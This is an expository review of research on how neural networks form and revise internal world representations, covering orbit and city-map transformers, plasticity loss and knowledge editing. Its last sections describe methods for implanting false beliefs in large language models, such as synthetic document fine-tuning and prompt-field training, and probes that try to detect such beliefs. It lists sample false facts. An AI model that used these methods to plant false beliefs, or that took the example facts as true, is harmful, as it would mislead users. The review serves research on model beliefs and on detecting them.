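Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked which inductive biases the orbital transformer had lacked. One problem was that neighbouring coordinate bins start out as unrelated tokens, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the published network, the best linear map from the tokens' initial representations to their coordinates reached only $R^2=0.86$. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, from which it would be hard to calculate a distance.

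Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up, and varied the length of the context. With 100 earlier positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe read the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, so a lower error did not mean a more Newtonian model.

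The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step $\Delta t$ and a planet of unit mass,

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec F_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

A network that receives $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ and has to output $\vec r_{t+1}$ must compute something very close to the force, because the force is the only other thing it needs. The force is therefore nearly part of the task, much as the label is for a network trained to label reviews. Limiting the context to two positions also works only because every simulated sun had the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in Vafa and colleagues' work, two positions would give the planet's velocity but not how strongly the sun pulls. Training could not make up for the missing third position, so the short context is a hinge in the same sense as the symmetric matrix.

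Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so it remains open whether the Newtonian networks would also extrapolate better. They speculate that only those networks could handle situations far outside the training data. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, a network that computes forces from distances might need to change little more than an exponent. A network that fits ellipses would need a new family of curves, because the planets would no longer move in ellipses.

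## How representations settle during training

The Keplerian and Newtonian networks finished training with different representations of the same orbits. We don't know when those representations formed, or whether more training could have turned one into the other. If a representation settles early, later data may improve a network's answers without changing its model of the environment.

### Seven tasks on one map

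Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, followed this process in small transformers that learn about a flat map of 5,075 real cities. The networks never receive coordinates. Each city's name is a random number, and the training text consists of questions about the cities with their answers. For example, `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769` gives the distance between two cities. Park first trained a separate network on each of the seven kinds of question. The last column of the table describes how the cities are arranged in the activations after training.

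| Task | What the answer gives | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Thin threads |
| Triangle area | Area between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | Direction from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within a group of others | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | Length of the outline around several cities | Often a sheet |
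| Crossing | Whether two line segments cross | None; the network failed to learn the task |

In the network trained on angles, the representations of the cities start out scattered at random. The error then stays level for a while as nearby cities gather into clusters. When the error drops, the clusters form a map from which a linear probe can read the coordinates. The probe's score starts to rise shortly before the answers improve.

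After that, the map hardly changes. Park compared pictures of the activations at six points in training for three of the tasks. About 15% of the way through, the arrangement was essentially final, although the error kept falling and the answers kept improving. The pictures show only the few directions in which the activations vary most, so smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. The improvement may have come from small corrections to the cities' positions, or from changes in the later steps that turn positions into an angle.

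The map probably didn't settle early because the training steps were small. The *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step, fell linearly over the run. If it ended at zero, as is usual for this kind of schedule, it was still at about 85% of its peak when the map settled. But the data never changed, so there was little to push the map to change once it fitted them. A representation that has stopped changing under constant data may still be easy to change with new data.

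The arrangement of the cities also depends on the task. A linear probe can recover the coordinates from all six networks that learned their task, yet the shapes in the table have little in common. The probe uses only the two directions that match the map, so it can succeed on two networks whose activations are organised quite differently.

### Agreement between networks

To compare whole arrangements, Park used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let $X$ be a table with one row of activations per city, from which we subtract the average row. The matrix $K=XX^{\mathsf T}$ then records how similar each pair of cities is inside the network. A second network with activations $Y$ gives $L=YY^{\mathsf T}$, and

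$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert},$$

where $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert K\rVert=\sqrt{\langle K,K\rangle}$. The score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three cities and each network has one activation. If the first network places them at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ and the second at $1$, $0$ and $-1$, the arrangements are mirror images and CKA is 1. If the second places them at $-1$, $1$ and $0$, CKA is 0.25.

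Pairs of networks trained on different single tasks had scores as low as 0.48, and the distance task differed most from the others. When Park trained each network on two tasks, every pair scored above 0.84. Even networks with no task in common averaged about 0.85 in the later layers, so shared tasks do not fully explain the higher scores. Adding a third task did not raise this average further. Training on several tasks also helped with the crossing task, which networks learned when they trained on it alongside any other task.

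This result bears on the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. One reason they gave is that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work well enough for all of them. Park's networks fit this explanation, but they all had the same architecture and learned about the same map, so they test only this explanation.

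The evidence for the wider hypothesis has weakened. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks. If two networks each produce $d$ independent random numbers for each of $n$ inputs, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and 8,192 numbers for each, that is 0.89. Activations in real networks vary mostly in fewer directions, which lowers the score, but wider networks still tend to score higher by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

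Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image belongs to which text and recalculating the score many times. If $\tau$ is the score that shuffled pairs exceed only 5% of the time, a score $s$ becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if this is negative. This resembles Garg's share of headroom, with the chance-level score as the baseline. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other.

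Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, just as two maps could both show Lisbon as Porto's nearest large neighbour but place it at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the measures behind this conclusion differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It also links all inputs by the shortest possible set of connections. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that larger models agree more on which inputs these connections join, though the trend weakens when the connections must also have similar lengths. So some large-scale structure may converge too, but exact geometry does not seem to.

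Park did not correct for chance, but chance can't explain the agreement Park found. The comparison used 256 numbers for each of about 4,500 cities, so the formula for random activations gives an agreement of only about 0.05. All the networks were also the same size, whether they had trained on one task or several.

### Adding Atlantis to the map

Park then trained a network on all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. This is an easier test than revision in the strict sense, because the new cities contradict nothing the network has learned and require only new coordinates, not a new rule or variable. A network that uses one map for every task should therefore be able to learn the cities' locations from one task and use them in the other six.

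Park fine-tuned copies of the network on 100,000 lines from a single task, each with at least one city in Atlantis. The data also included 20,000 lines from the original training and 256 lines per task without Atlantis, to keep the old abilities available. For numerical tasks, Park measured improvement as

$$\frac{\log(e_0/e)}{\log(e_0/e^*)},$$

where $e_0$ and $e$ are the errors on Atlantis before and after fine-tuning and $e^*$ is the usual error on ordinary cities. If the error falls from 1,000 to 100 and ordinary cities have an error of 10, the score is 0.5.

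Fine-tuning on angles improved the answers about Atlantis in all tasks, but fine-tuning on distances improved only the answers about distances. The distance data were sufficient to locate the new cities, because a city's distances to three others that aren't in a straight line determine its position, and there were about a thousand lines of data for each new city. The network apparently stored information about the new cities in a form that it used for distances but not for the other tasks.

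Distance was also the task whose network least resembled the others when each network was trained on a single task. Park calls such tasks *divergent*. The more similar two tasks' single-task networks were, the better fine-tuning on one task generally carried over to the other, although the correlation was noisy. This is odd because the fine-tuned network had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to have one map for them.

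Divergent tasks can also undo the benefit of other tasks. Park fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. The pairs that included distance tended to do worse. Park also fitted a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to read the positions of cities in Atlantis. The errors were almost ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included distances. Training on even a useful task such as angle may therefore fail to place new cities on the map if the network learns about them from distances at the same time.

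Two controls rule out simple explanations. When Atlantis was in the data from the start, the network placed it as accurately as any other city, so neither the architecture nor the location was the problem. A network twice as wide still did badly on task pairs that included distance. But the label "divergent" is based on a single task, and Park presents the link with CKA as a correlation.

A readable map can thus coexist with separate pathways for learning. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that conventionally trained networks tend to have *fractured, entangled* representations. A fractured representation handles a single piece of information in several unconnected places, and an entangled one mixes functions that should be independent. A network could have either problem and still perform well. Park suggests fracturing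 as one explanation for the failure with Atlantis. The other is that the map is sound, but gradient descent on distances fails to update it. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

### Is fine-tuning only a thin layer?

Some researchers doubt that fine-tuning gives networks fundamentally new abilities. In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues argued, using synthetic data, that fine-tuning only adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities learned in pretraining, the original training. Park cites several later studies that support this view.

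The Atlantis experiment supports a modest version of this claim. The network could already calculate angles and areas, and fine-tuning only extended this to more cities. But a wrapper around the angle task could not have improved answers about areas, so fine-tuning on angles must have changed something the tasks share. Fine-tuning on distances looks more like adding a wrapper. The claim also doesn't hold for every small network. In Internò and colleagues' simulations of exploding stars, the network apparently learned to predict the energy only during fine-tuning.

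### Critical learning periods

Atlantis tests whether a network can add to what it has learned. A harder case is when the early data were misleading and the network has to replace some of what it learned. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on clear ones. The longer the blurred phase lasted, the lower the final accuracy was, even after long training on clear pictures. They concluded that patterns learned during an early period of training are hard to overwrite later.

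Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment with a standard image network and found the same pattern. After the blurred phase, the network went through the full set of clear pictures 160 times and still did not catch up. But its learning rate had been falling all along, by 3% with each pass through the data. After 100 passes over blurred pictures, the rate was

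$$0.1\times0.97^{100}\approx0.005,$$

about a twentieth of its initial value. The network therefore had to replace its early features with much smaller steps than those that had created them.

When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the switch to clear pictures, the gap almost closed. In a related experiment, training the network first on only 1,000 clear pictures and then on the full set also reduced its final accuracy, but the reset eliminated this reduction. Smaller resets helped less, and restarting below the scheduled rate made accuracy worse. Much of the apparent critical period therefore came from the learning-rate schedule.

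The features learned early also contribute to the harm. Pawlak reports that in the original study, training on pure noise did less harm than training on blurred pictures. If only the lower learning rate mattered, both should have been equally harmful. Blurred pictures teach the network to rely on coarse shapes, which it then has to unlearn, whereas noise contains nothing useful to learn.

Resetting the learning rate also works less well when only part of the early data is bad. Pawlak found this after corrupting the pictures of some classes and leaving the others clear. The network often confused the affected classes with the clean ones, even when its overall accuracy was high. Revising a world-model is usually closer to this case, since most changes in an environment affect only part of it.

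Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain why even a constant learning rate can become too small. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, at least approximately. A step of a given size then matters less when the weights are large. For plain gradient descent, the *effective learning rate* is

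$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. Lyle and colleagues rescaled the weights and raised the rate again, which helped networks replace features from early training in image classification and in learning by trial and error. The increase has to be temporary, because large steps also prevent the fine adjustments that good performance needs.

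### Losing plasticity and forgetting

Critical periods concern a single change in the data. When the data change many times, networks can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem. In a typical test, a network learns a series of tasks, such as the same pictures with new random labels each time. Eventually it learns a new task less well than a network that starts from random weights.

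*Catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier, is a different problem from loss of plasticity. Suppose a network that plays Othello trains on NoMidFlip, the variant in which the middle discs of a trapped row keep their colour. The network has forgotten if it then makes illegal moves in ordinary Othello, and it has lost plasticity if it learns NoMidFlip more slowly than a new network would. One can detect forgetting by testing the network on the old game, but detecting a loss of plasticity requires training it on a new game and comparing its progress with another network's. A network can have either problem without the other. Fine-tuning with small steps, the usual way to limit forgetting, also limits how much the network can change.

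Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, describe two ways in which gradient descent can trap a network. One involves *frozen units*. A common type of unit outputs $h=\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$, where $x$ is its input and $w$ and $b$ are weights. Its weights change in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\begin{cases}\delta\,x & \text{if } w\cdot x+b>0,\\ 0 & \text{if } w\cdot x+b<0,\end{cases}$$

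where $\delta$ measures how the error depends on $h$. If $w\cdot x+b$ is negative for every input, the weights never change, whatever the task.

The other trap is *duplicated units*. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights have the same activation and the same effect on the error, so training keeps them identical and they do the work of one unit. Joudaki and colleagues confirmed this by adding exact copies of units to trained networks. The copies stayed identical under ordinary training. In simple networks, a single step with a little random noise was enough to start separating them, but noise had less effect in vision transformers.

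Joudaki and colleagues also argue that success on one task pushes networks towards these traps. A network that generalises well often compresses its inputs into a few features, which makes units redundant. If they are right, a network could become harder to revise because it has found a simple model of its current environment. But their duplicate units were artificial, and real networks may contain only approximate duplicates.

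Frozen units don't fully explain why language models lose plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those for the vocabulary, on eight languages in turn. After each cycle they tested plasticity by measuring how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models improved at first or were at their best after one cycle, and all eventually got worse. In a model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the MLP units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But a model with 12 million weights kept losing plasticity after its share of such units had stopped rising.

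*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) shows why highly varied activations, which researchers often take as a sign of plasticity, can be misleading. It describes a network with such activations that could not reduce its error at all on one particular task, because the changes it needed cancelled out exactly. With random weights instead, the network could remove nearly all the error in one step. The example is artificial, but it shows that plasticity depends on the new task as well as the network. The difference between angles and distances in Park's network suggests the same.

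### Gradual change

Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) compared abrupt switches with slower changes. In one experiment, a small network learned random labels for pictures of handwritten digits. With abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou instead blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Larger steps gave worse results.

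A network may adapt better to gradual changes in a task than to abrupt ones because the best weights for one step of a gradual change are close to the best weights for the next, so gradient descent can follow them. After an abrupt change, the old weights may lie near a poor solution that small updates don't lead away from. The proof of this covers only tasks that are slight, simple distortions of each other.

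Some changes cannot be gradual, such as whether a disc changes colour. Liu and Mou's alternative is to mix data from the old and new tasks and slowly raise the share of the new one. For NoMidFlip, this would mean adding its games a few at a time. Before the old game disappears from its data, the network might learn both games and select between them, as Chawla and colleagues' mixed networks do. Liu and Mou used small networks and synthetic tasks, so it is uncertain how much this would help a large language model.

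Models can also lose plasticity without abrupt changes in their training data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of their smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too.

### Networks or training schedules

Whether early settling is a limit of networks or of how people train them depends partly on what "limit" means. In these experiments, any difficulty seems to lie in getting from one set of weights to another rather than in the architecture. Park's network could represent Atlantis when it was in the data from the start, and Pawlak's could learn the features of clear pictures.

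For image classifiers, the learning-rate schedule explains most of the difficulty, since resetting the learning rate nearly removed it. For language models, *weight decay*, which continually pulls the weights towards zero, also matters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay adapt better to new tasks. Some of them were worse than other models after pretraining but better after fine-tuning. Choosing a model by its error at the end of pretraining can therefore favour one that is harder to change.

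The results on eight languages are the strongest evidence that resetting the schedule is not enough. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues restarted the learning rate for every language and cleared the optimiser's record of earlier steps, but the models still lost plasticity. The cause must have been in the weights. The effect was small, however, and came later in larger models. If $P$ is the number of weights outside the vocabulary, it began after about

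$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of five billion tokens. With the unrounded exponent, this predicts 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion such weights, which is more than three times larger than any they tested. A late and slow decline of this kind is a poor explanation for a map that settles in the first 15% of training.

Park fine-tuned at a learning rate 30 times lower than the initial rate in pretraining, so the schedule may have contributed to the failure with distances. But fine-tuning on angles succeeded at the same learning rate, so small steps can't be the whole explanation. Park chose the low rate to avoid catastrophic forgetting, and a higher one might have moved the old cities as well as the new. Park reports only one fine-tuning rate, so it's unclear whether larger steps would have put Atlantis on the shared map.

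## Changing a model's beliefs by changing its weights

The invented cities of Atlantis contradicted nothing that Park's network had learned. A fact that contradicts earlier training is harder to add, because other things the model has learned may depend on the old fact. *Knowledge editing*, or model editing, means trying to make a trained language model treat a chosen statement as true, usually by changing its weights. Researchers have used it to update models, correct single errors and remove sensitive information. They can also use it to test directly for revision, by changing one fact or law and checking what else changes.

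### The length of the year

Suppose a model learns that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Researchers call the further changes that a new fact requires its *ripple effects*, and in this case one of them might be the length of the year. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a star of mass $M$, the time for one orbit under each law is

$$T_{\text{square}}=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{GM}},\qquad T_{\text{cube}}=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^4}{G'M}},$$

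where $G'$ is the constant of the new law. It can't simply be the old $G$, because the two have different units, and the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law does not give its value. If we choose $G'$ so that the moon still takes a month to circle the Earth, the year becomes about 20 times longer. If we choose it so that the year stays the same, the moon needs only about 1.4 days. We could keep both by making the sun about 390 times heavier relative to the Earth, but Mars would then take 2.3 years to go round the sun instead of 1.9. Circular orbits are also unstable under an inverse cube law, so a small disturbance would send a planet spiralling inwards or outwards, and there might be no years at all.

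Changing the law means something else must change too, but the law alone doesn't determine what. The AGM postulate of minimal change doesn't determine this either, because each option requires giving up something different.

### What an edit request leaves open

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that this difficulty affects the whole field. At the time, researchers usually wrote an edit as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). They adjusted the weights until the model completed the matching prompt with the new object, then checked whether related answers had changed and unrelated ones had not. That check requires a list of the answers that should change, and Hase and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a list in general.

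One of their examples is the statement that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. This would be true if both were American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing whichever possible world is most similar to ours, but often nobody can say which world that is. Statements that something is not the case nearly always have this problem. A model told that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street learns almost nothing about where he or she does live.

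The right response also depends on what the model already believes. Seeing a green apple is slight evidence that all ravens are black, because it rules out one object that could have been a non-black raven. The strength of this evidence depends on how many unexamined objects one thinks there are. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, and a strange answer after an edit may be a reasonable consequence of the model's other beliefs.

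An edit also consists of only a sentence, with no source or surrounding conversation. A person who heard that Seattle's Space Needle is in London would ask who said so, and might conclude that the speaker was joking. The usual tests also don't specify whether the model should accept every edit or resist the false ones, although we would want a public chatbot to resist some of what its users tell it.

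Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model trained on the text of many authors may represent what each would say, so an edit could change one "character" without changing the others. Ordinary training also uses a fixed collection of text, which gives a model little reason to learn how to revise beliefs over time, so a few more steps of the same training may not produce anything like a rational revision. However, they mention some evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

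The objections about possible worlds and background beliefs apply to people too. A physicist told only that gravity follows an inverse cube law could not work out the length of the year either. The objections show that a test of revision has to describe the new world in enough detail to have a right answer, but not that models cannot revise anything.

### An edited model and an ideal one

To get correct answers of this kind, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some facts in it depend on others. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. The researchers generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a transformer with 83 million weights on them. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate what an ideal learner would believe before and after each edit.

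The Bayesian model counts sentences. If $n_o$ sentences name school $o$ as the place where a person studied, and there are $K$ possible schools, the probability of that school is

$$p(o)=\frac{1+n_o}{K+\sum_{o'} n_{o'}}.$$

For an occupation, it averages over the schools:

$$p(\text{job}\mid\text{person})=\sum_{\text{school}}p(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\;p(\text{school}\mid\text{person}).$$

Suppose there are only two schools, one for architecture and one for law, and eight sentences state that Arthur Green attended the architecture school. The probability that he went there is then $9/10$. If 80% of its graduates and 5% of the law graduates become architects, he is an architect with probability 0.725. Hase and colleagues count an edit as a number of new sentences, in some cases 1,000. Adding 1,000 sentences stating that he studied law raises the probability of the law school to $1001/1010\approx0.99$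 and lowers the probability that he is an architect to about 0.06.

They then edited the transformer by fine-tuning it on the new sentence, with a very small ("rank-one") change to its MLP weights. The table gives the share of its answers that matched the Bayesian model's after edits that should also have changed a dependent fact.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
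| A dependent fact about the same person or thing | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The same relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The edit changed the target fact without affecting other subjects, but the dependent fact almost never changed as it should have. The average error in the dependent fact's probability rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one example, the network learned that the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician but did not. The edit also did not carry over to the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

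Some of these failures existed before the edit. The network's probabilities for sentences with "not", "and" or "or" were already inconsistent, and editing hardly changed this. The network may also have memorised people's occupations separately, as Abe did with Ms. Smith's vote, in which case there was no connection through which the edit could spread. These are historical results from one editing method in a very small model from 2024, and Hase and colleagues expected that larger models might do better.

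### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much larger models and a more thorough teaching method. They introduced the term *belief depth* for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They measured it by *generality* (whether the model uses the fact in distant contexts), *robustness* (whether it keeps to the fact under pressure) and *internal representation* (whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true facts).

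They wrote 24 false facts of varying plausibility.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
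| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with background and consequences. This answers part of the objection about possible worlds, because the description can include what happens to the year.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting the facts, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. The simplest was a prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second method, AlphaEdit, is a form of *mechanistic editing*, which calculates a change to particular weights so that the model's representation of a subject leads to a new object. AlphaEdit can handle only short statements, so the researchers had to split each description into many separate edits.

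The third method was *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF). A language model wrote 40,000 documents for each fact, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all set in a world where the fact is true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to mention the implanted fact when nobody had asked about it.

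### Using the fact

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model questions that did not mention the false fact. One of their egregious facts is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

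Prompting and SDF both did well. Models used the implanted facts in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from them, though they used egregious facts less reliably in practical tasks. The false law of gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others. The scores for events after the cutoff are less informative, because the unedited model already found many of the false versions plausible.

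The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them, so that the documents ranged from paraphrases of a single description to a wide variety. The models all answered direct questions about the fact about equally well, but those trained on more varied documents used it much more when answering questions distantly related to it. A model can therefore learn to state a fact without connecting it to much else, as Hase and colleagues' small network did.

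### Keeping to the fact

Implanted facts were more robust with SDF than with prompting. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced how often SDF models gave answers consistent with the implanted fact, but it greatly reduced how often prompted models did. In another test, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave it up, while SDF models usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

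Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. It rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a fact as it reasoned. They suggest that training for reasoning does not currently reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs, so the result may not hold for later models.

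Belief in egregious facts was weaker. When the researchers showed a model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was real, neither prompting nor SDF led it to choose the egregious fact often. Asking a model to find the errors in a text that stated the fact also reduced belief in egregious facts considerably, but in plausible ones much less.

Belief also fell sharply when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true world. The unedited model was just as easy to sway in the opposite direction, and mostly adopted the false fact when a search result supported it. Both models relied heavily on authoritative text in the context, so this test shows little about what the weights held, including whether the implanted facts were shallow.

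### What probes can still detect

To test how models represent implanted facts internally, Slocum and colleagues first used a standard *truth probe*, trained to distinguish true from false statements about unrelated subjects. They counted a fact as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. Both prompting and SDF met this standard for most facts, but not for the most egregious ones. Prompted models passed the probe but still stopped asserting the implanted facts in debate, so passing it doesn't show that a belief will last.

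A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted with 20 false and 20 true facts. The researchers fitted an *adversarial probe*, one trained to find any direction in the activations that separates the implanted false facts from true statements. They implanted the true facts to stop the probe from simply detecting which statements came from synthetic documents. They also included 20 topics that they had not implanted, fitted the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out.

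This probe could identify most of the false facts. It missed only the most plausible ones, which were all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Models often acted on implanted facts that contradicted specialist or basic knowledge, but the probe could still distinguish these facts from true ones.

A probe may be able to distinguish an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The researchers split the direction the adversarial probe had found into parts and looked at what each part responded to. Some responded to false statements and others to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit a model that treats the fact as a supposition. But others responded to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents contained many more words for surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have detected the documents' tone.

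### Facts stated in the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that accepts whatever fact someone puts in a marked field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, and put the matching fact in the field before each document. They then tested the model on false facts it had never trained on and compared it with 25 other copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained with standard SDF on 10,000 documents about one fact.

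Their measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of answers that follow the fact without citing the prompt as its source, so an answer that begins with "according to the provided facts" does not count. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The model came close to those with the fact trained into their weights on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. In practical tasks it cited the prompt much more often. The gap was larger in robustness. When questions assumed the true fact, the models with trained-in facts kept to the false one more often in every class, and they also held out better when a user insisted that they were wrong. In a separate test with 80 facts, the model with the special field still asserted the fact after two objections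 in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model treated the fact as false internally. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after the original model had read a false fact, the average count was 0.53, compared with 0.01 after a true one. The count was also about 0.01 for the trained model when it read false facts in the special field, and for models with the fact trained into their weights.

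That low count is hard to interpret because it depends on the field. The trained models had a count of about 0.3 for false statements elsewhere in the prompt and almost zero for the same statements inside the field. They may have learned that nothing in the field needs checking, which would suppress the signs of disbelief whatever the field contained. The count also failed to predict which facts the model would hold on to under objections. The model held on to them only after a further stage of training, which rewarded answers that followed the fact without mentioning where it came from. This stage raised the belief rate, but it trained the model on almost exactly what the belief rate measures, as Sutradhar and Roger point out, so the higher rate is weaker evidence of belief.

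The method also worked less well in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B followed the facts in about 90% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%. Because it mostly reported the prompt's contents, the model had not come to treat the facts as its own knowledge.

Putting a fact in the prompt did have the advantage of affecting unrelated beliefs less. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The average probability given was 0.01 for the original model, 0.34 for models with a single false fact trained into their weights, and 0.12 for the model that takes facts from its prompt. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Training a false fact into the weights can thus make a model more likely to believe in invented things unrelated to that fact.

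### Does a fact that spreads revise the model?

If an implanted fact affects a model's answers to distantly related questions, the model may have revised its world-model. An isolated sentence in memory would not change its estimate of how many planets astronomers will find. Slocum and colleagues describe generality as a measure of how far a fact has become part of the model's picture of the world.

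But prompted models did well on the same questions with unchanged weights, so a model can apply a new fact widely and still keep the knowledge it contradicts. Sutradhar and Roger's model is an even clearer case. They chose its learning rate so that, when the field was absent, the model believed the false facts no more than the original did. Its old knowledge was therefore still available, although it could reason from a false fact to distant consequences with hardly a sign of disbelief in its activations.

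The model may also have learned some of the consequences directly from the documents. Each description of a false world included consequences of the false fact, and the model read 40,000 documents based on that description. It might answer a question about distant planets by reasoning from the new law, or by recalling a document that mentioned how the law affects the search for them. One could separate these by leaving a consequence, such as the length of the year, out of every document and asking about it afterwards. Hase and colleagues' test avoided this ambiguity because the edit contained only one sentence, and in that test the model did not extend the new fact to its consequences.

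A rival explanation is that the model keeps the old knowledge alongside the new, and the context determines which it uses. Slocum and colleagues report a case that fits this explanation well. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated this law, it correctly called the law false. If the inverse cube law had replaced the inverse square law everywhere, the model should have found nothing wrong with the text.

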